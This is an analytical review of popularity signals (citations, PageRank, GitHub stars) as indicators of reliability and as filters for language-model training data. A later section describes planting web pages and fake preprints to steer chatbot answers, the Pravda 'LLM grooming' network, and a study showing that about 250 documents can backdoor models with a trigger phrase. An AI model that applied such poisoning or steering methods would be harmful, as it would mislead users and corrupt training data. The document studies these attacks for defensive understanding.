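A similar pattern can arise without any leniency. A surprising claim seemed unlikely before the study, so the same evidence leaves it less certain than a claim that seemed plausible from the start. For example, a study might detect a real effect 80% of the time and report a nonexistent one 5% of the time. If half of the claims tested this way are true, 94% of the positive results are correct. If only one claim in ten is true, that falls to 64%. A journal that applied the same standard to every paper would still have a higher error rate among its surprising results.

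Dougherty and Horne found that, in the 100-study psychology project, findings that participating researchers rated as more surprising replicated less often, although the Bayes factor was inconclusive. They also cite two studies, one of social psychology and one of cognitive neuroscience, which found that journals with higher impact factors tended to publish research with lower statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. The correlation was about −0.42. In the 80-paper study, the papers that bettors expected to fail had more citations, so at least some experts could see the weaknesses.

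But the explanation also requires authors to cite surprising findings more, and the psychology project provides little evidence of that. More surprising findings were less likely to replicate in that project, but citation counts didn't predict which findings would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they can't test their explanation because they don't know which papers the journals rejected or why they accepted the others. They also mention text analyses in which words such as "remarkable" and "unexpected" did not predict whether a finding would replicate. That is weak evidence against the explanation, since readers can find a result remarkable even if the paper doesn't describe it that way.

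Sample size could produce the same pattern. A small study usually reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large, so published small studies tend to exaggerate effects. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers, which favours studies with strong, significant results. If so, small samples would lead to both more citations and more failed replications, whether or not the findings were surprising. The papers that replicated in the 80-paper study had higher statistical power, as this account predicts. Once a paper has more citations for any of these reasons, cumulative advantage can maintain its lead.

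### Highly cited medical trials

Medicine is another test case, because later trials often check influential treatments. In 2005, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis published a study of highly cited clinical research from 1990 to 2003. Later work had confirmed 44% of the studies and contradicted 16%. Another 16% had reported larger effects than later studies found, and nobody had adequately tested the remaining 24%.

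da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, repeated the exercise with newer research and found better results. They identified 89 studies of treatments or preventive measures with more than 2,000 citations each, all from high-impact medical journals. Then they looked for later evidence at least as strong as the original, such as a larger trial or a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. Only 24 of the 89 had such a test, and 20 of these (83%) held up. The original effects were on average 1.03 times the size of the later ones, so there was no sign of exaggeration.

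With so few studies, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 68% to 98%. The later evidence was not always independent, since a meta-analysis could include the original trial if that trial supplied less than half of the participants. But the criteria were sometimes harsh. An early trial of the cancer drug nivolumab found that tumours shrank in 13% of patients, while later evidence showed 27%. The margins of error don't overlap, so the two results disagree by the study's criterion, even though the drug worked better than the first trial suggested.

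The study can't show that citations identify reliable trials, because it has no group of less-cited trials for comparison. Of the 89 studies, 81 were randomized controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, and 80 appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Many countries require researchers to register a trial's plan in advance, which makes it harder to change the analysis after seeing the data. Trials with these features might be just as reliable with 200 citations as with 2,000. Da Costa and colleagues planned to compare the citation rates of confirmed and contradicted studies, but four contradicted studies are too few for a useful comparison.

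More dependable work does get more citations in at least one field. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* compares computer models of biological processes whose published results other researchers could reproduce with models whose results they could not. Among models from 2013 to 2020, the reproducible ones had 3.4 more citations on average, or about 30% more. Reproducing a model means getting the same output from the same equations, which is an easier test than replication with new data. A reproducible model can still describe the biology wrongly. Researchers in this field often build on earlier models, so they may discover that one doesn't work before they cite it, whereas a psychologist who cites an experiment in an introduction rarely gets that chance.

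### Citations and other indicators in the SCORE programme

The largest recent body of replication evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The psychologist Brian Nosek directs the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that helped run SCORE. In *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust* (Brown, 2026), he explained that DARPA wanted automated indicators of whether a finding is credible, and he called current indicators such as "was it peer reviewed?" simplistic.

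SCORE drew its papers from a wider range of fields than the earlier projects. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. By the usual criterion of a significant effect in the same direction, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The median effect size was a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure is based on only 13 papers.

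Tyner and colleagues applied 12 other criteria for success, such as whether the new estimate fell within the original margin of error. Depending on the criterion, between 28.6% and 74.8% of papers replicated. The results of any study of citations and replication therefore depend partly on how it defines success. Chance or a small change in method can also make a true finding fail a single replication. Such errors tend to weaken the measured relation between citations and reliability, whether positive or negative, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove there is none.

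Abatayo and colleagues, in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared SCORE's results with other possible indicators of credibility. Besides replication, they looked at whether other researchers could reproduce the original analysis and whether the finding survived alternative analyses of the same data. The absolute correlations between these measures and the other indicators ranged from 0.01 to 0.55, with a median of 0.08.

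A correlation of 0.08 is very small. If an indicator with this correlation split papers into two equal groups in a field where half of all findings replicate, about 54% of the higher group and 46% of the lower group would replicate. Being in the higher group would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.17, slightly less than the 1.2 in the earlier invented example. But the median summarizes a varied set of indicators, so it isn't an estimate for citation counts in particular. At least one indicator, at the top of the range, was much more informative than the median suggests.

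People who read the papers were 76–78% accurate in predicting whether the findings would replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The Center concludes that broadly applicable shortcuts to establishing reliability are unlikely to exist.

### Citations and expert ratings

Citation counts predict what experts think of a paper better than they predict whether its findings replicate. The largest comparisons use the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment in which panels of academics grade work from British universities on originality, significance and rigour. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall et al., 2023) compared the grades of 87,739 journal articles with their citation counts, adjusted for field and year. The correlation was positive in all 34 subject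 areas, ranging from about 0.1 to about 0.5, and was generally higher in medicine and the physical sciences than in the arts and humanities. But no field had a citation count above which every article received the top grade.

These correlations probably understate how well citations match a stable expert opinion, because experts often disagree with one another. Dougherty and Horne describe an experiment at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, in which two panels reviewed the same submissions. The organizers estimated that about 60% of decisions were arbitrary, compared with 78% if the panels had decided at random. If two reviewers' grades correlate at only 0.36, even a perfect measure of their shared opinion can't correlate with one reviewer's grade at more than 0.6, the square root of 0.36, so a correlation of 0.5 would be close to the maximum.

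Averaging over many papers removes much of this noise. Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, argued that assessors should compare citations and grades for whole institutions within a field, because the REF is meant to judge institutions. They found that the two agreed quite well at that level in physics, clinical medicine and public health, and that citations might be able to replace peer review in those fields.

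However, neither comparison tests reliability. The panels read papers but did not repeat the studies, and they combined rigour with originality and significance in a single grade. Citations could therefore correlate with the grades only because more significant papers are cited more. Some panels, including the one for clinical medicine, could also consult citation counts while grading, which may have increased the agreement.

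Dougherty and Horne report that earlier comparisons, mostly of individual papers, found weak or inconsistent relations between citations and expert ratings. Even in fields where citations work well for judging whole institutions, they are less accurate for a single paper, because errors that cancel out across hundreds of papers don't cancel out for one. These errors affect search tools that rank papers by citations, since such tools have to judge each paper individually.

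## PageRank and the manipulation of links, citations and stars

When a count decides which sources people see, some people will fake the count. Web search engines faced this problem early because they ranked pages by links. The best-known link score is PageRank, which Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, introduced in 1998. It descends from citation analysis. In 1976, Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin proposed rating scientific journals by the citations they receive, with citations from influential journals counting for more. PageRank rates web pages by their incoming links in much the same way.

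### The random surfer

Imagine someone who surfs the web forever. At each step, with probability d (usually 0.85), the surfer follows a randomly chosen link on the current page. Otherwise the surfer jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

Here N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page j that links to page i, and L(j) is the number of links on page j. The first term comes from random jumps, which reach all pages equally often. The second term comes from links. A page with ten links passes d times a tenth of its score along each one.

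Take a web of three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With d = 0.85, the first term is 0.15/3 = 0.05, so:

PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)

PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2

PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

Solving these equations gives the scores in the third column.

| Page | Inbound links | PageRank | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.388 | 1.5 |
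| B | 1 | 0.215 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.397 | 2 |

A and B each have one inbound link, but A's score is much higher because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links only to A. B's link comes from A, which splits its score between two pages.

The last column shows harmonic centrality, Common Crawl's other link score, which depends on how many links away the other pages are. Page C is one link from A and B is two links away, so A scores 1 + 1/2. A page that can't reach A would add nothing.

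Fake pages raise this score little on a large web, because each adds at most 1 and a well-connected site among tens of millions may score in the millions. A single link from such a site raises the score far more. Any page that can reach the site in k links can then reach the target in at most k + 1, and 1/(k + 1) is at least half of 1/k. The target's score is therefore at least half the site's, however many other links the site has. If the crawler records links in comment sections, a link there counts as much as one in an article.

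### Link farms

A link farm is a group of pages that exists to raise the score of one page, the target. Suppose m farm pages link only to the target, the target links back only to them, and nobody else links to any of these pages. If T is the target's PageRank and F is that of each farm page, the formula gives:

T = (1 − d)/N + d × m × F

F = (1 − d)/N + d × T/m

Putting the second equation into the first gives:

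T × (1 − d²) = (1 − d)(1 + dm)/N

Since 1 − d² = (1 − d)(1 + d), this simplifies to:

T = (1 + dm)/((1 + d)N)

The average page has a score of 1/N. With d = 0.85 and 1,000 farm pages, the target's score is 851/1.85 times the average, or about 460 times, even though no page outside the farm links to it.

The farm's score comes from the random jumps. Each jump is as likely to land on a given farm page as on any other page, and the surfer can leave the farm only by jumping again. The farm's total PageRank therefore equals its share of the web's pages, (m + 1)/N, and its links move about 46% of that to the target. If the target linked to outside pages that never led back, it would score only about 128 times the average. Linking back to the farm pages multiplies that score by 1/(1 − d²), or 3.6. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, note that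 an ordinary page can often raise its PageRank three- to fourfold in this way with a single partner.

PageRank is so unevenly distributed that a score of 460 times the average doesn't put a page at the top. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) computed PageRank for the 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed in August 2003. The top 86 sites held 5% of the total score, or about 18,000 times the average each. The next 665 sites held another 5%, or about 2,300 times the average each. By the formula above, a farm of about 5,000 sites would have been enough to put its target in this second group.

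Some spam sites had achieved high PageRank. Gyöngyi and colleagues ordered sites from highest to lowest PageRank, divided them into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total, and examined 50 sites from each group. Almost 20% of the usable sites sampled from the second group, which contained 665 sites, were spam. The share peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth groups.

### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed TrustRank, in which the surfer jumps only to seeds, which are sites that a person has examined and approved. The term (1 − d)/N becomes (1 − d)/S for each of the S seeds and zero for every other site. Each site then divides 85% of its trust among the sites it links to. The method relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones.

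A link farm with no links from outside now scores zero, whatever its size. If its target gets one outside link that passes on a score of f, the farm pages can still pass back the score they receive from the target, which raises the target's score to f/(1 − d²), or 3.6f. One farm page is enough to do this, and adding more doesn't raise the score further.

Gyöngyi and colleagues looked for sites from which trust would spread widely by running PageRank with all the links reversed and taking the top 25,000. Many of these were spam, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory. The researchers kept the roughly 7,900 sites that appeared in major directories and checked the first 1,250 by hand. They accepted 178, all controlled by an identifiable organization such as a university, company or government body.

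These 178 seeds were enough to remove nearly all spam from the top five groups. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average. One of the researchers, who had learned the work by watching a search company's experts, made all the judgements, so some bias is possible. The result doesn't measure reliability, because the judgements concerned deception of search engines. A site that published false medical advice without such tricks would have counted as good.

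TrustRank can also score good sites too low and spam too high. More than 13 million sites had no inbound links and therefore scored zero, however good they were. In the paper's seven-page example, a person checks three pages chosen by the method and rejects one as spam. That page still scores higher than one of the good pages because an approved page links to it.

### The false-identity theorem

A better formula can't remove the need for outside information. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no non-trivial symmetric score can fully resist an attacker who creates false identities, known as sybils. Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if relabelling the pages doesn't change it, so it depends only on the pattern of links. PageRank is symmetric because its random jumps treat all pages alike. "Non-trivial" excludes scores such as one that gives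 every page the same value, which nobody can manipulate but which doesn't rank the pages.

Suppose page V ranks below page W under a symmetric score, which depends only on the pattern of links. V's owner copies every page and link on the web, with no links between the copy and the original. The copy of W has the same place in the pattern as the real W, so the score must give both the same value. V's owner now has a page that ties with W.

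Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*, use the same doubled web in a broader proof that one of the two halves must receive at least half of the total score. If the formula has no list of trusted pages, that half could just as well be the fake one, so an attacker can capture half of the total without acquiring any real pages.

New pages are free in Cheng and Friedman's model, but nobody could actually copy the whole web, and the attacker's gain and cost can't be calculated from the theorem. Hopcroft and Sheldon call Cheng and Friedman's definition of resistance very strong, since it requires that false identities never improve anyone's rank. But according to Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, the theorem holds even if the attacker may add only one false identity. In PageRank, a page with no inbound links has 0.15 times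 the average score. By the link-farm formula with m = 1, one false partner raises this to the average.

The theorem doesn't apply to a score that uses a named list of seeds, because the list makes the score asymmetric. An attacker can copy all of a seed's links, but the copy isn't on the list, so the surfer never jumps to it. Asymmetric scores can still be manipulated, as the factor of 3.6 under TrustRank shows, but some resist completely. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* credits Cheng and Friedman with proving this for certain scores, and Loiseau gives PathRank as an example, which ranks by the shortest path from a chosen starting point. False identities can't shorten the attacker's own path, because any path through them must pass through the attacker first.

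Hopcroft and Sheldon remove the factor of 3.6 differently, scoring each page by the probability that the surfer reaches it before the first random jump. The page's own links can't affect this score, since the surfer follows them only after arriving. A page may still lower a competitor's score by withdrawing links, but it can't overtake a page with at least twice its score just by changing its own links. If all jumps lead to trusted pages, creating false pages doesn't help either.

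The drawback is that somebody has to choose the seeds, and the ranking depends on that choice. With a single seed and a jump probability of 0.15, the seed gets at least 15% of the total score, even if no page links to it. Farach-Colton and colleagues call this kind of error "distortion". They measure it by comparing a page's score with the score it would get from a surfer who only follows links, on webs where such a surfer can reach every page. At the extreme, a ranking that gives a score only to trusted pages is impossible to spam but leaves out almost the whole web.

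They compromise by computing a separate score from each of several seeds and keeping the lowest one for each page. Being close to one seed then doesn't help a page that scores low from the others. With k seeds, an attack may need as little as about 1/(3k) of the resources it would need with a single seed, but the distortion is usually much smaller. The guarantee holds only on a web where the position of a surfer following links soon depends little on the starting page.

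In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison point out that the seeds may cover some topics poorly and that TrustRank favours larger communities. They got better results by computing trust separately for each topic. Attackers can also try to obtain links from trusted sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spammers who posted links on unmoderated message boards, or who attracted links by publishing useful material, such as software manuals, with hidden links to spam.

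### Purchased citations and false references

A plain citation count is easier to inflate than PageRank because it gives every citing paper the same weight. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas demonstrated this in *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2014). They put six documents by an invented author on a university website, each citing the same 129 papers from their own research group. Google Scholar, an index of academic work, added 774 citations to the group's papers, six for each.

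The same weakness remained a decade later. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented a researcher who specialized in fake news. They used ChatGPT to write 20 papers and uploaded them to preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review. Each paper cited the other 19, which gave the profile 20 × 19 = 380 citations and an h-index of 19 (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each). Google Scholar soon ranked the invented researcher 36th in the field by citations.

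The 20 papers work like a link farm, but adding papers would raise their citation count much faster than their total PageRank. Forty papers that all cited one another would produce 1,560 citations, about four times as many as 20 papers. Under PageRank, a closed group of 40 pages would have only twice the total score of a group of 20, because a group with no links from outside gets no more than its share of the random jumps.

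Ibrahim and colleagues also paid a commercial service $300 for 50 citations for their invented researcher. Very few psychology articles collect that many within three years, so such a purchase could move an obscure paper in that field almost into the most-cited group. The experiment shows that citations can be bought, but not how many researchers buy them.

A reference can count as a citation without appearing in the citing paper. When a publisher registers an article, it sends a list of the references to Crossref, a registry whose records other indexes use. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2024), in *Sneaked references*, compared these records with the articles themselves for three journals from one publisher. At least 5,978 of the 65,836 references they studied (9%) existed only in the records, and these mainly inflated the citation counts of two authors. The citation index they examined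 had also missed at least 56% of the references that did appear in the articles, so its counts were too low for many other authors.

Readers would never notice these references, because finding them requires comparing each article with its registered reference list. Tools that rank papers by citations usually use that list without checking it. The 9% figure comes from three journals that had already aroused suspicion, so it isn't an estimate for scholarly publishing in general.

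### Fake stars

GitHub stars are even cheaper to buy. Marlow (2023) bought some for a test project at the software company Dagster and described the results in *Tracking the Fake GitHub Star Black Market*. One seller charged €0.85 per star, and all 100 stars bought from that seller were still there a month later.

The largest study of fake stars is *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched GitHub's public activity records for accounts that starred a project and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. They flagged about six million stars and found that the activity rose sharply in 2024. In July 2024, about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars that month appeared to be involved in a fake-star campaign.

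The stars are only "suspected" because GitHub's records don't show who paid for them. But GitHub had since removed about 90% of the flagged projects, which suggests that most of the suspicions were justified. Most of the flagged projects were short-lived and contained malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. A burst of stars was therefore partly a warning sign for newcomers choosing among suddenly popular projects.

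Some longer-lived projects seem to have bought stars to attract real users. The fake stars brought in some real ones for less than two months, then became a burden. In the music-market experiments, by contrast, the popularity suggested by false download counts became real for most songs. Developers who try a program soon find out whether it works, which may limit how long false popularity lasts.

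Fake stars can also affect AI systems that use stars to select code for training. Intel's ControlFlag, which looks for typing errors in code, learned common patterns only from projects with at least 100 stars, using stars as a sign of quality. At €0.85 each, 100 stars cost €85. Hasabnis (2022), in *Are Machine Programming Systems using Right Source-Code Measures to Select Code Repositories?*, warned that an attacker could degrade the system by buying stars for bad code.

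Hasabnis also tested whether the threshold helped when nobody was manipulating stars. ControlFlag performed no better with patterns from 250 projects above 100 stars than with patterns from 250 projects below. Among projects with more than 100 stars, a ranking that combined popularity with measures of maintenance, style errors and security problems did select better training data on the main test, but not on a second one. The study was preliminary and covered one system, and its main test used a single software library. It measured how useful the code was to ControlFlag, not whether the code worked correctly.

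### Pages planted to influence AI answers

Since 2025, several investigations have examined whether people can steer chatbots by publishing web pages. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites were hard to navigate and had few human readers, the group suspected that they were meant for the software that collects text for AI systems, a practice it called "LLM grooming". The inference is plausible given the sites' design, but the group had no direct evidence of the operators' intentions.

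More reputable sites also linked to the network. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found nearly 2,000 links to it on Wikipedia, across 44 languages. Under a scheme like TrustRank, these links could pass trust to the network if Wikipedia, or a site that links to Wikipedia, were a seed.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI developers, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways, for a total of 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 34% of the answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%. Only 56 answers (12%) linked to an article from the network. A chatbot that repeated a claim without linking to the network may have found it elsewhere, since the network mostly copies material from other outlets.

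Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to sites in the network, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. These references were concentrated in answers to questions on which reputable outlets had published little. They conclude that gaps in the available information, or "data voids", explain the results better than successful manipulation does.

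The two studies differ less on how often chatbots cite the network (12% against 8%) than on how often they repeat false claims (34% against 5%). Part of the second difference probably comes from how NewsGuard worded its questions. It used a neutral version, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that asked for text promoting it. Those versions fairly test what happens when someone wants a false article, but they overstate what an ordinary user would see. The choice of topics could also account for much of the difference, since one study used 13 questions and the other 15 claims.

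The data-void explanation is compatible with manipulation. Someone who wants to influence an answer has the best chance on subjects that few other pages discuss, and a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many such gaps, whether or not its operators look for them. The lower figures do, however, count against the idea that volume alone overwhelms well-covered subjects.

A single web page can be enough to influence AI answers on a subject with little other coverage. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described publishing a page on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Google responded that such examples involve very uncommon searches that don't reflect what users normally experience. The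 search consultant Lily Ray replied that Google itself says about 15% of its daily searches are new.

The search-marketing company Ahrefs tested what happens when an official source contradicts the planted pages. In December 2025 its writer Mateusz Makosiewicz described inventing a company that sold luxury paperweights and publishing three conflicting false stories about it. The invented company's own website denied the stories. ChatGPT mostly relied on the denial, but several other AI tools repeated details from the false stories. Roger Montti objected in *Search Engine Journal* that many of the questions were worded as if the false details were true. The false stories also supplied specific names and numbers, while the official site mostly withheld them. The result may therefore show that AI tools tend to use pages that answer the question, which would also explain why planted pages work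 so well on obscure subjects.

Planted academic papers can have the same effect. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake preprints about it in 2024. The papers contained obvious jokes and stated that they were made up. *Nature* reported in April 2026 that several leading chatbots had nevertheless described the condition as real, and that other researchers had cited the fake work in a journal article. Nothing had been written about the condition before these texts were planted, so this was another data void. We can't infer from this case how often a fake preprint could change an answer about a well-studied disease.

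All of these tests examined finished chatbots, most of which could search the web. A link in an answer shows that the system found the page when someone asked the question, but not that the page was in the training data or changed what the model had learned. Developers can block a site from a search tool much more easily than they can remove its influence from a trained model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. An attacker may therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of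 the training data. But the trigger phrase was rare, and no other documents taught the models a different response to it. A false claim about a war or a vaccine would have to compete with all the other training text on the subject.

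## Popularity signals in the choice of pretraining data

A planted page can affect what a model learns only if developers collect and keep it. They throw away most of the web text they collect, and since the first large language models, popularity signals have influenced what they keep.

### From Reddit links to trained classifiers

For GPT-2, OpenAI let Reddit users choose the pages directly through the 3-karma rule, but this gave too little text for the larger models that followed. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI used Common Crawl and trained a classifier to recognize pages that resembled text it already trusted, which came from an enlarged version of the Reddit-linked collection, Wikipedia and books. OpenAI then kept each page with a probability that rose with its classifier score, from about 0.2% at a score of 0 to about 42% at a score of 0.9.

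When Meta built LLaMA in 2023, it trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites from randomly chosen pages, and discarded those not classified as references. RedPajama, an open attempt to recreate LLaMA's data, used a classifier to identify pages similar to Wikipedia articles or references, according to *GneissWeb*.

A Wikipedia citation should be better evidence of reliability than an upvote, because Wikipedia's rules tell editors to cite reliable sources. Editors don't always do so. Wikipedia has nearly 2,000 links to the Pravda network, which would make the network's pages eligible as good examples under such a scheme. The larger problem is that the classifier scored pages by their wording, not by whether Wikipedia cited them.

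Newer open datasets have mostly replaced these filters with classifiers trained on question-and-answer text or on pages that a language model has graded. One of the most widely used of these classifiers, from DataComp-LM (DCLM), still uses Reddit votes.

### How a vote becomes a judgement of style

Li and colleagues trained the DCLM classifier on 400,000 documents. They drew the 200,000 negative examples at random from web pages that had passed basic cleaning. Half of the 200,000 positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models, and half came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. For the Reddit examples, they paired each question with its highest-scoring answer if the answer had at least 5 karma and the thread had at least three comments.

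The classifier gives a weight to every word and every pair of neighbouring words. A page's score depends on the average of these weights, z:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights so that positive examples score close to 1 and negative ones close to 0. The cut-off was the top 10% of scores. Looser cut-offs of 15% and 20% produced slightly worse models.

This calculation can't detect a false claim. If the clinic in the earlier example changed "shortens colds by two days" to "does not shorten colds", only a few of the weights in the average would differ, and the page's score would barely change. Through the classifier, a small number of votes also affects the scores of a very large number of documents. The raw collection holds 200 billion documents, or about two million for each Reddit thread among the positive examples.

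Li and colleagues also tried other positive examples and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset. The core score in the table averages 22 benchmark tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Positive examples | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
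| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Of the four sets, the pages that Reddit users had linked to gave the lowest core score, and the set with highly rated Reddit explanations gave the highest. This doesn't show that the votes helped, because half of the examples in that set had nothing to do with Reddit, and none of the sets included low-rated answers from the same forum for comparison. The question-and-answer format may well matter more than the votes, since many of the benchmarks consist of questions.

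*GneissWeb* combined the DCLM classifier with a second one that relies on language models instead of votes. The second classifier's positive examples were 190,000 documents written by a model and 10,000 web pages that a model had graded highly for educational value.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, still describe the DCLM classifier as widely used but argue that it makes the training data too uniform. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on different selections from Common Crawl. Training on the classifier's top 40% gave an average score of 50.2% on seven language tasks, compared with 48.9% for a method that favours pages unlike those already selected and 47.7% for random pages.

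On code, the order of the first two reversed. The model trained on the more varied selection needed 2.56 bits to encode each byte, compared with 2.67 for the classifier's selection (lower is better). Ma and colleagues conclude that the classifier excludes too many pages related to code. The model trained on random pages needed 2.73 bits, so the classifier's selection was still better for code than no filtering.

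### Tests of link counts

Selecting pages by link scores, which already exist for nearly every site, did worse than random sampling in one test. Li and colleagues sorted pages into five groups by the PageRank of their host (the site that serves them) and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each group. The five models' core scores ranged from 26.1 to 27.3, and the model trained on the group with the highest PageRank had the lowest score. A model trained on a random sample from all five groups scored 27.8.

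The scores did not rise with PageRank, as they should have if links identified useful text. The mixture may have scored best because it was more varied. Some of these differences could also be due to chance, because Li and colleagues could not do enough repeated runs to measure how much the scores vary.

Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, also found no benefit from a score closely related to PageRank. They had more success with betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. A model trained on equal parts data from central and peripheral hosts averaged 41.4% on 23 tasks, compared with 39.8% for random selection. Central hosts, which include Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia, helped with symbolic reasoning, while peripheral hosts helped with science and factual knowledge.

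In this experiment, a host's position on the web was a better indicator of the kind of text it holds than of the text's quality. The result doesn't mean that obscure sites are more accurate. One of the peripheral hosts that Badoni and colleagues list is a small site with travel-health advice, and their method can't check whether that advice is accurate.

Links also matter earlier, when a crawler decides what to download. In *Craw4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) simulated this choice on a collection of 900 million English pages. They had each simulated crawler gather 20 million pages, then trained a 411-million-parameter model on those pages. They compared the results with an ideal case, a model trained on pages from the tenth of the collection with the highest DCLM scores.

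| How the crawler chose pages | Share of the ideal benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Most inbound links first | 69.5% |
| At random | 78.1% |
| Highest DCLM score first | 95.3% |

Following links was therefore worse than choosing at random. Yu and colleagues then let the first two crawlers collect twice as many pages and keep the half with the higher DCLM scores. Both improved, but the crawler that followed links still did worse, at 83.3% compared with 87.7%.

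*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* examined harmonic centrality, the main score Common Crawl uses to guide its crawler. In a simulation where the crawler could fetch only a tenth of the pages, crawling the most central hosts first found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as crawling in random order, depending on which classifier scored them. An order based on advance knowledge of which hosts had the best pages would have found 4 to 8 times as many as random order.

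Language accounts for part of this weak result. The DCLM classifier was trained on English text, yet it gives a typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and a typical English one a score of 0.0005. Centrality also varies with language, so mixing languages obscures any relation between centrality and score. Among English hosts alone, the correlation turns positive, but at 0.064 it is too small to be very useful. Language can't explain why links did worse than chance in *Craw4LLM*, because that simulation used only English pages.

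In a simulation, a crawler that sampled three pages from each host and then concentrated on the hosts with the best samples found up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages as one that crawled every host equally. In the actual crawl of early 2024, how thoroughly Common Crawl covered a host had almost no relation to the quality scores of the host's pages. The study estimates that this crawl missed 58 million high-scoring pages with known addresses, and that a disproportionate share of them came from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. However, Common Crawl aims for a broad sample of the web and did not design its crawler to collect training data.

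### Tests of GitHub stars

Developers of coding models have often used stars to select code. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this by training 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript code, with and without requiring projects to have at least 5 stars. The requirement cut the data by 69%, from 268 to 83 gigabytes.

The model trained on the filtered data performed worse in all three languages. The share of programming problems it could solve in at least one of 100 attempts fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. Its accuracy at filling in a missing line of Java fell from 64% to 54%.

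Ben Allal and colleagues conclude that the filter made the data worse as well as reducing the amount. Both models trained on 118 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the one with less data repeated it more. At about three characters per token, it would have gone through the filtered data around four times, compared with 1.3 times for the other model. That repetition could have caused the gap between the models, but they report that the gap opened early in training, probably before repetition could have had much effect.

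*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same 5-star threshold, and the unfiltered data again gave better benchmark results. The model trained on filtered data still had a lower training loss, meaning that it predicted its own training text more accurately. Huang and colleagues suggest that the starred code was of higher quality but less varied. However, the lower loss is weak evidence of higher quality, because more uniform code is easier to predict, whether or not it is good.

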